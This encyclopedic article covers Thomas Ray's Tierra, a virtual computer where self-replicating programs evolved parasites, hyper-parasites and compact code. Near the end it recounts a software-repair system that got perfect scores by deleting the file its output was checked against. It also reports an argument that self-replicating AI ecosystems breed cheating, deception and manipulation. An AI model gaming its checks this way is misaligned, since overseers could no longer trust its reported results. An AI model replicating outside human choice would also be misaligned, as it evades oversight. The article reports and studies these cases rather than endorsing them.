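# Tierra: Thomas Ray's evolving self-replicating programs

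## The virtual computer and its first program

Tierra is a virtual computer, a machine that exists only as software on a real one, in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time and memory. Thomas Ray, a tropical ecologist at the University of Delaware, wrote it in the last months of 1989 and first ran it on 3 January 1990. He put one program into its memory, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself. He never had to write another, and its descendants included parasites that he had not planned. Tierra became one of the best-known experiments in artificial life, the field that tries to build living or lifelike systems.

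### What Ray wanted

Ray had worked at Delaware since 1981, mostly on rain forest ecology. He had no formal training in computer science, according to *Digital Darwinism* (1992), a profile in the university's magazine, *Messenger*. The idea for Tierra came from a chance conversation while he was a graduate student at Harvard. A Go player from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab explained the game to him in terms of stones living or dying, and mentioned that one could write a computer program that replicates itself. Ray recalled to Grow by Ginkgo (2021) that the man called it "trivial" when he asked how.

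Writing a self-replicating program was not trivial for Ray, who could barely program, and he went back to studying vines and beetles for about a decade. In 1988 he bought his first personal computer. Its software included a debugger, which shows a program running step by step, and watching his own programs this way convinced him that he could do it. But when he raised the subject at a graduate seminar in ecology, he was "virtually laughed out of the room", as he recalled in Levy's *Artificial life* (1992).

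Ray (1991) makes the scientific case in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. Biologists have only one example of life to study, life on earth, so they can't tell which of its features belong to life in general and which are local accidents. Ray proposed to make another example, to "synthesize rather than simulate life". Other researchers with similar ambitions set up something like the chemistry of the early earth and hoped that replicators would form. Ray complained to Levy that the physicists at Los Alamos "want life to evolve virtually from quarks". He planned instead to write a working replicator by hand and aim for a later event, the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of animal body plans appeared in a geologically short time.

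Ray wrote that he would call a system living if it is self-replicating and capable of open-ended evolution. He offered this as his own view and did not expect general agreement. He wanted synthetic life to evolve structures that its maker had neither built in nor foreseen. Computer viruses and worms copy themselves, and so do some programs in Core War, a game described by A. K. Dewdney in *Scientific American* in 1984, in which programs fight each other in a computer's memory. Ray accepted that all these programs replicate but did not consider them alive, because they do not evolve and probably cannot.

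The requirement of self-replication excludes most of the evolutionary simulations of the time. In those, a genome is passive data. The simulator mutates it, scores it with a fitness function (a formula the programmer has chosen to decide which genomes reproduce), and copies the winners. Ray objected that whoever does the copying also fixes what counts as success. If the creatures copy themselves, no outside formula has to rank them, and they may succeed in ways the programmer never considered. Thirty years later, Ray told Grow by Ginkgo that he was satisfied to define life as "anything that self-replicates and evolves", which is a looser definition than his 1991 one because it leaves out "open-ended".

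### Why an imaginary computer

Ray first planned to run his creatures in the memory of a real machine. Levy writes that Ray intended to use an isolated personal computer labelled "containment facility", with metal bars across the disk drive and the serial port. It was reasonable to worry that the programs might escape. In November 1988 a student's worm had spread across the Internet even though it could not adapt. Programs under natural selection would have become harder to remove the longer people tried.

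Ray took the plan to Los Alamos, where he met with Chris Langton, who had organized the first workshop on artificial life, and Langton's colleague Doyne Farmer. They suggested that Ray instead invent a computer, simulate it, and write his creatures in its own language. This was possible because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, including one that nobody has built. The creatures' code would be meaningless outside the simulation, and Ray later compared the danger to that of a text file in a word processor.

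He had two more reasons for using a virtual machine. The first was portability. Creatures written for a particular chip would become obsolete with it, but he could move a simulated machine to new hardware. The second concerned machine code, the list of numbers in memory that a processor works through. Each number stands for an elementary operation, such as adding, copying or jumping to another part of the list. The processor keeps the few values it is working on in small stores of its own, called registers. Another register, the instruction pointer, holds the address of the next instruction to execute. After each instruction the pointer moves forward one place, unless the instruction was a jump.

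Ordinary machine code is brittle. Almost no possible sequence of instructions is a working program, so a random change to one that works will almost certainly break it. Ray remarked that this point might make the other two moot, since code that cannot evolve cannot become dangerous by evolving. Langton and Farmer warned him that brittleness would probably defeat his own system too, and Ray expected years of work before he saw any evolution. Grow by Ginkgo reports that Stephanie Forrest, a specialist in genetic algorithms who remembered his visit, said in a 1995 documentary that she had thought the project was hopeless.

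### A language that survives damage

Each creature in Tierra has its own virtual processor, with two registers for addresses, two for numbers, an error flag, an instruction pointer and a stack that holds up to ten values. The language these processors run differs from ordinary machine code in two ways, both of which Ray borrowed from molecular biology.

Ray wanted Tierra's instruction set to be about the same size as the genetic code, in which living cells translate 64 codons, the three-letter words of DNA, into 20 amino acids. His set has 32 instructions. Some versions of Redcode, the language of Core War, have only ten operations, but most of those carry one or two operands, numbers that tell them what to act on. Because a mutation can change an operand as easily as an operation, Ray counted each combination of operation and operands as a separate instruction, and calculated that Redcode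 has about 10<sup>11</sup>. Tierra's instructions have no numeric operands and act only on the registers and the stack. A program that needs a number makes it by setting a register to zero, flipping the lowest bit to get 1, and shifting the bits left, which doubles the value each time.

Thirty-two instructions fit exactly into five bits, so every five-bit pattern is an instruction. Chris Adami, a Caltech researcher who ran his own experiments with the system, considered this the key to the whole design. He points out in *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems* that flipping a bit always produces another valid instruction, though not necessarily a useful one. The biological parallel may have been drawn partly in hindsight, since Ray told Levy that he had worked out how many instructions a replicator would need, rounded the number off, and used that.

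The second departure is how a program refers to places in memory. In most machine codes, a jump includes the numeric address of its destination. Proteins bind to each other without addresses, drifting until a surface on one meets a surface that fits it on another. Tierra imitates this with two instructions that do nothing, written here as 0 and 1. A short sequence of them, called a template, serves as a label.

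Suppose a creature contains the jump instruction, JMP, followed by 0001. The system searches outward from the jump in both directions for the nearest complement, 1110, in which each 0 becomes a 1 and each 1 a 0. It then moves the instruction pointer to just after that pattern, and execution resumes there. The search generally extends no more than 200 to 400 instructions. If there is no 1110 within range, the processor sets its error flag and ignores the jump. These labels work wherever the code is in memory. The search can also continue past the creature's own code, and the first parasites depended on this to survive.

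How much each of the two choices contributed is uncertain. Adami credits the five-bit code. Levy credits the templates, because memory is so full of possible matches that even a creature with an altered template can find one. Ray's own arithmetic suggests that templates are more fragile than that. Flipping any of four of the five bits in a template element turns it into another instruction, which destroys the template or changes its length. Only flipping the fifth exchanges 0 and 1. Ray had no experiment to settle the matter because the design had worked on the first attempt, and in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* he concedes that he did not know which features were essential.

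### Memory, time and death

The creatures live in the soup, a block of memory that holds 60,000 instructions in most of the early runs. In Core War, programs wreck each other by overwriting each other's code. Ray wanted something like a cell membrane to prevent this, so he gave each creature the exclusive right to write in the block of memory it occupies. A creature may also request one more block in which to build a daughter, but it loses the right to write there when the daughter separates. Ray called the membrane semi-permeable because any creature can still read and execute another's code, though it can't change it.

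Processor time is the energy of this world. The slicer, a part of Tierra's operating system, goes round a circular queue and lets each creature execute a small number of instructions in its turn, which approximates a world where all of them run at once. A newborn enters the queue just ahead of its mother, so every other creature has a turn before it does. Ray could make the size of the slice depend on the size of the creature:

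slice ∝ (length in instructions)<sup>*p*</sup>

When *p* = 1, a creature of 80 instructions gets twice the slice of a creature of 40, and length itself is neither an advantage nor a disadvantage. Selection favours large creatures when *p* is above 1 and small ones when it is below 1. When *p* = 0, every creature gets an equal slice, and shorter programs have an advantage because they need fewer instructions to copy themselves.

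Without deaths, the soup would fill up and everything would stop. The reaper, another part of the operating system, begins to kill when creatures occupy a set share of the memory, typically 80 per cent. It keeps its own queue, which newborns join at the bottom, and kills the creature at the top. Each time a creature makes an error, such as a jump to a missing template, it moves up one place unless the creature ahead of it has made more errors. It moves down one place when it succeeds at either of two more difficult instructions, which Adami identifies as the request for memory and the division from the daughter. Faulty programs therefore die young and sound ones last longer, but nearly all eventually reach the top as they age. To kill a creature, the reaper removes it from both queues and releases its memory, but leaves its code in the soup until something writes over it.

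Variation has three sources. The system flips bits at random anywhere in the soup, as cosmic rays might, at a rate of about one bit for every 10,000 instructions executed, so no creature can last forever. Copying is more error-prone, with about one bit flipped for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, which alters about one in 12 to one in 31 copies of an 80-instruction program. Finally, instructions sometimes execute incorrectly. One that should add one may add two or nothing, and one that should shift bits one place to the left may shift them two places or none. In one series of experiments, Ray made these execution errors two-thirds as frequent per generation as copying errors, and the random flips half as frequent.

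### The ancestor

Ray wrote the first program while debugging the simulator, because he needed a self-replicating program to test it with. The program could only replicate, and he gave it no features meant to help it evolve. He called it the ancestor. Its formal name is 0080aaa, where the number is its length and the letters mark it as the first genotype of that length on record. Tierra's log also lists each genotype's parent, and gives the ancestor's as "human".

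Ray published the code with a comment on each line. It opens with the template 1111 and closes with 1110, followed by one filler instruction that separates the creature from its neighbour. The code doesn't record where in the soup the creature lies or how long it is, so the program first measures itself. It makes the number 4, the length of a template, by flipping and shifting bits. It then searches backward with 0000 and finds its opening template, 1111. The search returns the address just after the template, so the program subtracts 4 to get its starting point. A forward search with 0001 finds the 1110 at the other end. The program adds one to include the filler, then subtracts the start from the end, which leaves its length, 80, in a register.

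The program now enters a loop that it repeats for the rest of its life. One instruction obtains a block of 80 places in memory for a daughter. The next is a call, a jump that stores the place to return to, and its template sends the instruction pointer to the copying routine further down. This routine saves the daughter's address, the mother's address and the length on the stack, then starts a smaller loop. It copies one instruction from mother to daughter, subtracts one from the remaining count, tests whether the count has reached zero, moves both addresses forward by one and jumps back. At zero it leaves the loop, restores the three saved values and returns. A divide instruction then separates the daughter from the mother and gives it its own instruction pointer. Finally, a jump leads back to the request for memory, so the mother does not measure itself again.

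Forty-eight of the first program's 80 instructions are template elements, which form twelve templates of four instructions each. Six of the templates are labels, and the other six are the complements used to find those labels. Three more instructions are fillers, and the remaining 29 carry out the program's operations.

The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one. The first copy takes more because the ancestor measures itself only once, in its first 27 instructions, and a single jump replaces them for each later copy. Almost all the other instructions are executed in the copying loop, which runs ten instructions for each one it copies. Four of those ten are template elements that the pointer only passes over. Shorter descendants could save many of these instructions.

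The soup filled to the reaper's threshold after about 400,000 instructions, when it held some 375 creatures and the daughters they were still building. Ray's Toshiba laptop executed 12 million instructions an hour, so this took about two minutes. From then on space was scarce, and a typical creature reproduced once before it died.

### How far the program copies itself

Ray's definition of life begins with "self-replicating", but the ancestor gets a good deal of help from the system in copying itself. It finds its own ends through searches that the system carries out. It works out how much memory it needs, and the operating system finds the space, killing another creature if necessary. The ancestor then copies its code one instruction at a time. When it executes the divide instruction, the system creates a processor for the daughter and enters her in the two queues. The slicer gives both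 creatures time to run. Taylor (1999) observes in his thesis, *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, that a Tierran program produces the copied instructions from nothing, whereas an organism would have to gather the parts.

That does not make the word wrong. Taylor uses the logician Lars Löfgren's definitions, under which an object reproduces itself only relative to a surrounding and may rely on that surrounding's properties. Reproduction in a surrounding with no properties is a different notion that raises logical problems, and a living cell does not meet it either. It is harder to say how much help from the surrounding is too much. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) give the example of red dye spreading through water, which nobody would call a self-replicating organism. They note that John von Neumann, who designed the first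 self-replicating automaton in the 1940s, never formally defined what separates true self-replication from such cases.

Unlike the dye, the ancestor contains the procedure for copying itself, which it passes to its daughter with everything else. This distinguishes Tierra from the simulations Ray objected to, in which the simulator does the copying and mutation cannot change the method. The difference is a matter of degree, however, because significant parts of the process remain implicit in Tierra's operating system, as Taylor argued in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* (1999).

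Carrying one's own copying routine also has a drawback, because in Tierra a mutation in the routine generally stops the copying. A daughter born without a working routine cannot reproduce unless another creature's routine is within reach. Mutations in DNA seldom stop it from being copied, since enzymes will copy a strand whatever its sequence. Taylor suspected that Tierra's dependence on a working routine might limit how far such creatures can evolve.

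## How parasites evolved and what followed

In a full soup, another creature's copying routine is usually within reach. Ray saw the effect of this during the first run, on a bar chart of creatures by length. Creatures of 79 instructions had already overtaken the ancestor when creatures of only 45 began to multiply. According to Levy, Ray believed that a program needed at least about 60 instructions to copy itself. The short creatures still became as common as any others in the soup. After that, their numbers rose when the longer creatures declined and fell when the longer creatures recovered.

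These were the first parasites, creatures that have no copying routine of their own and reproduce by running a neighbour's. A parasite can't alter its host, because only the host can write in its own memory, and the host's processor keeps working for the host. The parasite harms the host only by competing for memory and for turns from the slicer. Ray therefore called these creatures commensal, the ecological term for an organism that benefits from another without directly affecting it.

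Ray (1996), in *Ecological Evolution*, lists two resources that one creature can exploit in another: the information in its code and its processor time. A parasite uses only the information. Hyper-parasites, which evolved later, capture a parasite's processor and use its time, so the parasite stops reproducing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, calls the first practice informational parasitism and the second energy parasitism.

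### One flipped bit

Ray gives an example of a single error that produces a parasite. The template 1110 marks the ancestor's end and occupies instructions 75 to 78 (counting from 0). The copying routine begins at instruction 40 with the template 1100, which becomes 1110 if the lowest bit of instruction 42 flips. When a creature born with this error measures itself, its forward search for the end template stops 35 places too early, so it calculates a length of 45 instead of 80. It then requests 45 places in memory for its daughter, which receives only instructions 0 to 44.

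The mutant mother has to run a neighbour's copying routine to produce even this first daughter, because the flipped bit also removed the label of its own routine. Its call looks for 1100 and finds no match in its own code. Ray does not mention this, but it follows from his listing.

The daughter, 0045aaa, has the code for measuring itself and the loop that requests memory and divides, but no copying routine. It also has the template 1110 near its end, so it correctly measures its length as 45 instructions. When it executes its call, the system searches outward for the template 1100, up to a limit that usually takes in two to five creatures of the ancestor's size on each side. If the system finds a host's copying routine, the parasite's instruction pointer moves there.

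The host's copy routine copies whatever the registers of the processor running it point to. The parasite's registers hold the parasite's address and length, so the routine copies the parasite. The return instruction at the end of the routine then sends the parasite's instruction pointer back to the parasite's own code, which executes the divide. Meanwhile, the host can run the same routine with its own processor. Ray (1996) writes in *parasites* that the parasite replicates almost twice as fast as the host because it has only about half as much code to copy.

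At Ray's usual rates of copying error, this bit flips about once in every 5,000 to 12,500 births, or once in every 4 to 10 million instructions the system executes. Other errors can have similar effects, and parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Levy reports that this happened in run after run.

### Resistance and the way round it

Some creatures of 79 instructions resisted parasites. Ray put one parasite, 0045aaa, into a soup between two individuals of genotype 0079aab. The parasite reproduced a little and then died out. When he repeated the test with the ancestor in place of 0079aab, host and parasite coexisted indefinitely. In runs where evolution continued, 79-instruction creatures sometimes dominated for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing to spread.

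Ray does not explain how the resistance worked, but Levy does, presumably from conversations with him. In Levy's account, a resistant host no longer records its location and length after reproducing. A parasite cannot make another copy without finding these values in its registers. The host loses them too, so it has to measure itself again each time, which requires processor time and extra code. This would fit the parasite's brief initial success in Ray's test. It fits 0079aab less well, since that genotype is one instruction shorter than the ancestor, and Levy may have been describing another host.

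*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* mentions a different defence, in which the parasites' templates no longer match the hosts'. A host that changed the label of its copying routine would also have to change its own call to match, because either change alone would leave it dependent on its neighbours. The two defences may have evolved in different runs.

Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally invaded communities of 79-instruction programs. Ray tested fifteen 51-instruction genotypes against 0079aab, and only one, 0051aao, could live alongside it. It descends directly from 0045aaa, with seven instructions replacing instruction 39, a filler that only keeps two templates apart. Ray did not know where the seven had come from or how they overcame the resistance. Levy writes that the new parasites could measure themselves again and so recover the values they had lost. That would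 explain why they were longer, but the other fourteen genotypes were the same length and failed, so extra length was not enough.

### Capturing processors

Ray read the next creatures' code to work out how they functioned. Genotype 0080gai is as long as the ancestor and differs from it in 19 instructions. It can reproduce alone, but it is also a hyper-parasite. Two of the changes affect a parasite that runs its copying routine. The routine now ends with a jump to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of a return, so the parasite's pointer stays in the hyper-parasite's code rather than going back to the parasite's.

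That alone would not help the hyper-parasite, since the parasite's registers would still hold the parasite's address and length. The other change is that 0080gai measures itself again after every reproduction. When the parasite's processor executes this code, it loads the hyper-parasite's address and length, and from then on it copies the hyper-parasite. Ray (1996), in *hyper-parasites*, illustrates a hyper-parasite using its own processor and a captured one to produce two daughters at once. In the ancestor's code, remeasuring would add only about 3 per cent to the work of each copy.

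Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and took over the soup. The remaining creatures were close relatives with similar code, which Ray considered the condition under which cooperation can evolve. Creatures of 61 instructions soon dominated, among them 0061acg, which can reproduce only next to others like itself. To measure itself again, 0061acg has to return to its start, but it jumps to a template at its end instead. This works only if a similar creature sits just before it in memory. The jump then lands in that neighbour's tail, and the pointer runs off the end of the neighbour into the start of 0061acg.

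Ray tentatively suggests ("it appears") that this roundabout method helped the creatures to shrink. They had shortened their templates from four instructions to three, which cut the number of possible templates from sixteen to eight. In his account, catching one another's jumps let them use some templates for two purposes. He reports no experiment that tested this explanation or the role of kinship.

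Cheaters can exploit this kind of cooperation. Genotype 0027aab, which has 27 instructions, sits between two social creatures and catches the instruction pointer as it passes from one to the other. It loads its own address and length into the registers, then sends the pointer on to the social creature, skipping the code that creature uses to measure itself. As a result, the social creature's processor copies the cheater.

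According to Levy, the first round, from parasites to resistance and back, took about ten minutes. The whole sequence up to the cheats took a billion instructions, which would have taken Ray's laptop three and a half days to run.

### Experiments without mutation

Ray could set the mutation rates to zero and watch a fixed set of genotypes interact. When parasites were present, he also had to require that offspring be identical to their parents, because parasites copy sloppily and move pieces of code from one creature to another. This is enough to cause evolution without mutation. He had not worked out how it happens, but suspected that parasites do not distinguish the code of a living creature from that of a dead or half-built one.

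In these conditions, hosts and parasites went through the population cycles that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra derived for predators and prey in the 1920s. Parasites multiply faster while hosts are common. As hosts become scarce, most parasites can no longer find a host's copying routine within the search limit. Their calls fail, so the reaper kills them sooner, and the hosts recover.

Another series of experiments pitted self-replicating creatures of different lengths against each other in an environment that favoured short ones. A creature of 79 instructions and one of 80 or 81 settled into a small, stable cycle. Against a creature of length 82, the cycle lasted about 4 million instructions and then became chaotic, but neither side gained an advantage. A creature of length 93 became extinct after about 6 million instructions. One of length 89 lasted less than a million because that particular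 genotype executed about 40 per cent more instructions than normal to copy itself.

Ray then tested how a parasite affects a larger community. He started with self-copying creatures of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest lengths remained. When he repeated the run with the parasite 0045aaa added, 15 of the 20 host lengths survived, along with the parasite. Ray compared this to the effect of a keystone species, whose presence allows many others to coexist. The ecologist Robert Paine had described such an effect among seashore animals in 1966.

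Ray reports only one run of each kind, so it is impossible to tell how much of the large difference was due to the parasite. Several of his pairings had been chaotic, and in a chaotic system a slightly different starting arrangement can lead to a very different outcome. The result also doesn't show how a parasite would protect the longer hosts.

A University of Oklahoma dissertation, *Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation*, studied a related question by adding hand-designed predators to Tierra. These predators run on processor time taken from their prey. With mutation off, several competing kinds of prey coexisted stably if the predators took more than a proportional share of the most common kind, but coexistence broke down if they took each kind in proportion to its numbers. It is not clear that the parasite 0045aaa exploited the most common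 host disproportionately, since it runs the nearest copying routine, whichever host that belongs to. With mutation on, communities under persistent heavy predation were significantly more diverse than communities without predators. Prey evolved templates that the predators could not find, and the predators' templates changed in response.

### Whether anyone designed it

Ray told Levy of the parasites, "In my wildest dreams that was what I wanted". Nobody designed parasitism, in the sense that neither the ancestor nor the operating system contains any code for it. Ray went further and argued that the creatures "invent their own fitness functions".

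Ray argues that because memory is the same everywhere and the slicer allocates processor time quite evenly, selection can at first only reward creatures that copy themselves with less processor time. Once some creatures run the code of others, selection also rewards better ways to exploit others and to avoid being exploited. Ray compares this to marine algae, which competed only in using light and nutrients efficiently before there were grazers. If one kind began to engulf others, selection would begin to favour capture and digestion in that kind, and defences in the rest. He cites the palaeontologist Steven Stanley's theory that adaptation to other organisms, more than to the physical environment, drove the diversification of life.

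Ray also applied a test of emergence that Peter Cariani had developed for robots. Under this test, something has emerged if a system changes so much that an observer's initial model no longer describes its behavior. Cariani distinguished three kinds of emergence. Syntactic emergence is a change in a system's computations, which any self-modifying program can show. Semantic emergence is a change in how symbols relate to the world through sensing and acting. Pragmatic emergence, which Cariani ranked highest, is a change in the criteria that control selection.

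Tierra has no contact with the physical world, so Ray treated the soup as the world and the processors as the place where the symbols were, and he found all three kinds of emergence. His example of semantic emergence was a run in which creatures lost the template at their end. They measured the distance from their beginning to a template in their middle and doubled it to get their length, so the middle template had come to mean "centre". His example of pragmatic emergence was parasites and the defences against them.

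Whether parasites count as emergent depends on the observer's model. They would for someone who expected the creatures only to copy themselves faster, but someone who had studied the operating system might have predicted them, since the call from 0045aaa works only because template searches and execution can cross from one creature into another. The slicer also mattered, because short code is much less of an advantage when slices are proportional to length. Ray found that small parasites proliferated under selection for small size, and he explored ecology in detail only in communities under that selection.

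Ray knew he had set these limits. In the same paper he writes that the operating system and the instruction set "determine the topology of possible interactions between individuals", and he gives the relationship of parasite and host as an example. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, raises this as an objection. The language let a program find a place in a neighbour's code and read or execute what was there, which made parasitism and related interactions possible but excluded many other conceivable ones. Taylor adds that organisms in such systems cannot easily evolve new ways of sensing and acting, because the programmer has fixed the boundary between organism and environment. This weakens Ray's case for semantic emergence in particular, because the creatures that measured half their length had found a new use for an existing search instruction.

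A narrower version of Ray's claim holds. He decided what creatures could do to one another, and mutation and selection determined which of those possibilities occurred and in what order. The first parasite is weak evidence of invention because it differed from the ancestor by only one bit. The hyper-parasite is stronger evidence because it differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions and needs both of its crucial changes to capture a parasite's processor.

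### Parasites in other systems

Parasites also arise outside Tierra. Spirov (2023), in *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites*, reviews computer models and laboratory experiments with replicating molecules, and concludes that parasites are inevitable and appear almost at once in both. In this literature, a parasite is any faulty copy that can no longer replicate others but that working replicators still copy. Such a parasite may do nothing but use up resources, and 0045aaa is close to that.

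These freeloaders can destroy a system. Spirov's example is the hypercycle, a model by Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster in which one molecule helps a second to replicate, the second helps a third, and the third helps the first. A mutant that accepts help without giving any can stop the cycle. Enclosing the molecules in separate compartments protects them effectively, because freeloaders then ruin only the compartment they are in. Tierra has no such compartments, but the search limit may have a similar effect, since a parasite can exploit only the hosts near it.

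The more elaborate interactions arise less readily in other systems. Adami and two colleagues built Avida in 1993, following Tierra's example, and Spirov recounts that Zaman and colleagues deliberately added parasites to it in 2011. The researchers set how much processor time a parasite takes from its host, and a parasite can infect a new host only if it performs a computing task that the host also performs. In experiments published in 2014, hosts that evolved alongside these parasites became more complex than hosts that evolved without them.

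Seoane and Solé (2019), in *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life*, found a similar effect in a much simpler model. Their hosts are strings of bits that gain a reward by predicting another string, the environment, and their parasites gain a reward by predicting the hosts. Longer hosts are harder to predict but take more resources to maintain. A host can also escape by behaving partly at random, though it then predicts the environment less well. This helps only when parasites take a moderate share of the reward, because parasites that take little die out anyway and those that take a lot survive even on a completely random host.

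The researchers supplied the parasites in both cases, so these experiments show how parasites affect their hosts but not how readily parasites arise. The researchers also measured complexity in ways that have no direct counterpart in Tierra, where the social creatures that followed the hyper-parasites were about a quarter shorter than the ancestor.

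## Unplanned optimization and what AI researchers draw from it

Parasites had short code because they relied on a neighbour's copying routine. Creatures that copied themselves unaided also became shorter and faster, and Ray measured by how much.

Optimization usually means improvement towards a goal that a programmer has set. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) gives the example of engineers using genetic algorithms to improve bus schedules. Tierra's creatures had no such goal, but those that executed fewer instructions to copy themselves tended to leave more descendants, so their code became common. Ray used efficiency only to compare one run with another.

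### Eight mutation rates

Ray tried eight mutation rates in runs that favoured small creatures and lasted 500 million instructions. At the highest rate, a copying mutation affected every creature in each generation. Each lower rate was half the one above it, down to one creature in 128.

At the two highest mutation rates, the population often died out. Among the rates without that risk, creatures' efficiency improved fastest at one mutation per four generations and more slowly at each lower rate. However, creatures varied most in length, and those of different lengths coexisted longest, at one mutation per eight or 16 generations.

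Ray then repeated the run at one mutation per four generations, changing only the seed of the random number generator. Some runs improved gradually and others in bursts. In every run, the programs stopped getting shorter at some point, however long he let it continue. The shortest length reached was 22 instructions in the best case, and 27 or 30 in others. Ray concluded that runs can get stuck at a local optimum, a program that evolution cannot easily improve although a better one exists. The 22-instruction program shows that a better one existed for the runs that stopped at 27 and 30, though nobody showed that 22 is the minimum.

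### Copying in 146 steps

One of the shortest creatures, 0022abn, makes its first daughter in 146 steps. The ancestor takes 839, or 5.75 times as many. A factor of about 3.6 comes from having less code to copy, and the remaining factor of 1.6 comes from using fewer steps per instruction copied.

Most of the code that 0022abn lacks is templates, which serve as labels. The ancestor has 48 template elements and 0022abn has five, largely because the ancestor's templates are four instructions long and 0022abn's are only one. The shorter creature also has no separate copying routine, so it needs no call. It stores its own starting address on the stack before it starts copying. When the copy is complete, a return instruction sends the instruction pointer to that address, so the creature doesn't need a jump and its template.

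In the code, the divide instruction comes before the request for memory, so the first time it runs there is no daughter to separate and it produces an error. By the time the pointer returns to the instruction, the daughter is complete, and the instruction separates it from the parent.

### The unrolled loop

Ray let another run continue for 15 billion instructions and examined 0072etq, a creature alive at the end. Its copying loop uses a technique that programmers call unrolling the loop. The ancestor tests its count and jumps back after every instruction it copies. An unrolled loop copies several instructions in each pass, so it tests and jumps less often.

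The program 0072etq copies three instructions per pass through its unrolled loop in 18 steps, or six per instruction, compared with the ancestor's ten. But 0022abn also needs only six, without unrolling. 0072etq does no better because it subtracts from the count six times per pass, when three should be enough. With three subtractions, each pass would take 15 steps, or five per instruction.

The extra subtractions result from another adaptation. This run used the size-neutral setting, in which a creature's slice of processor time is proportional to its size. Tierra measures a creature's size by the block of memory it owns, whether or not code fills the block. 0072etq has only 36 instructions. It measures itself, doubles the result by shifting its bits one place to the left, and requests 72 memory locations for its daughter. The daughter therefore receives twice the processor time that its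 code would otherwise get.

The doubled number also serves as the count for the copying loop. The loop subtracts two from the count for each instruction it copies. Each pass copies three instructions, so 12 passes bring the count from 72 to zero and copy 36 instructions. If the loop subtracted only one per instruction, it would copy 72. One of the six subtractions in each pass is a bit flip. The count is always odd at that point, so changing its lowest bit from 1 to 0 reduces it by one.

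A creature with a double slice can execute six steps in the time a creature with a normal slice takes to execute three. Ray does not discuss the drawbacks of the extra memory. The soup can hold only half as many creatures of this kind, but when one of them needs space, the reaper usually kills some other creature to make room, so much of the harm falls on the rest of the population.

Ray called the code a clever technique in a style "no human would use (unless perhaps very intoxicated)". He wondered how random bit flips could have produced it, since the loop works only when every part is in place. He had not studied the run in detail, so the intermediate stages are unknown.

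### Exploiting the rules without a goal

The doubled memory claim resembles a familiar problem in AI, in which a system scores well on its programmer's formula without doing what the programmer wanted. The 2018 collection of anecdotes that describes Tierra's parasites also includes such cases. In one, GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, produced a program that got perfect scores by deleting the file its output was to be compared with. *The artificial life lesson*, on the blog adaptivesoftware, distinguishes such cases from Tierra's parasites, which arose in a system with no specified goal.

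That distinction is sound for parasites, but 0072etq is harder to classify. Nobody had set the creatures a goal, so there was none to misstate. But the slicer's rule was meant to be neutral about length, and it used the size of the memory block as a stand-in for the length of the code. 0072etq made the two differ and gained from the difference, so it exploited a badly specified rule for sharing out resources.

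A plainer case arose when Thearling and Ray (1994), in *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, gave creatures more than one processor. They added an instruction that splits a creature's processor into two, both running the same code. Each processor received its own full time slice, and a creature could have up to 16. They wrote a new 82-instruction ancestor with two processors, each of which copied half of the code.

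In one of the first runs, creatures seemed to copy their entire code in two clock cycles, which should have been impossible even with 16 processors. Tierra simulates processors one after another, and a processor that split carried its unused time over to its next turn. The creatures split their processors three times to make eight, and each processor then ran long enough to copy a whole daughter alone. The next processor released that daughter and started on another. Thearling and Ray had wanted the processors to share the work of copying, so they treated this as a bug.

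Their first correction cancelled the rest of a time slice when a processor split. This stopped the trick but also meant that creatures lost time when they added processors, and they evolved from two processors to four and no further. In one run the change to four came after about 215 million cycles and cut reproduction time by 30 per cent, although the creatures grew from 44 instructions to 52. Fifteen of the 52 only made the length divisible by four, so that each processor had an equal share to copy. Later creatures shrank to 40 instructions by losing padding four instructions at a time.

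Thearling and Ray then made Tierra switch between a creature's processors after every instruction, which removed the penalty. Creatures soon evolved to use 16 processors, the maximum allowed, unsurprisingly, since each additional processor came with its own supply of time. All the processors did the same job on different parts of the code. Thearling and Ray thought that a real division of labour would require harder problems than copying.

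Adami had similar trouble with Avida. He recalls in *Digital Evolution* that his team would run the early versions overnight and find in the morning that a bug had sent evolution in a strange direction.

### The hope of useful software

Ray proposed using this kind of optimization to improve ordinary software. Pieces of software would be inserted into creatures, and the creatures would be rewarded with processor time according to how well and efficiently the inserted code ran. A translator would then convert the improved code back for use on real machines. Ray estimated that a chip built on Tierra's principles would speed up evolution about a hundredfold, and that a massively parallel machine might add another five or six orders of magnitude. He called the plan artificial selection, acknowledging that it would bring back a goal chosen by a programmer.

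Avida adopted part of the idea. Its programs run faster if they perform logical operations (Schmidgall, 2021, *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*). But Avida became mainly a tool for biological research, and Ray's approach of turning creatures into applications does not seem to have led to practical software.

Programs now evolve to perform useful tasks, but by a different method from Tierra's. A large language model rewrites a program, a test scores the new version, and the better versions go on to further rounds. Hintze notes that the language model supplies the mutations but does not itself reproduce. The programs don't copy themselves either, so this method lacks the feature that Ray thought made natural selection more creative than a programmer's formula.

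### From Tierra to AI

Recent writers on AI draw conclusions of varying strength from Tierra. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), which proposes an ecology of evolving neural networks, credits Tierra with showing that evolution does not depend on what the organisms are made of. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) infer that copying under limited resources leads to Darwinian dynamics.

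Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw the most ambitious inference in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which competition determines which ones do. Tierra is one of their examples of an ecosystem. They argue that in ecosystems selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even when the replicators are very simple.

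The argument would apply to AI only if AI systems copied themselves, their copies inherited variations, and competition for scarce resources determined which variants multiplied. These conditions correspond to the requirements for evolution in *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform*: replication, heritable variation and differential fitness.

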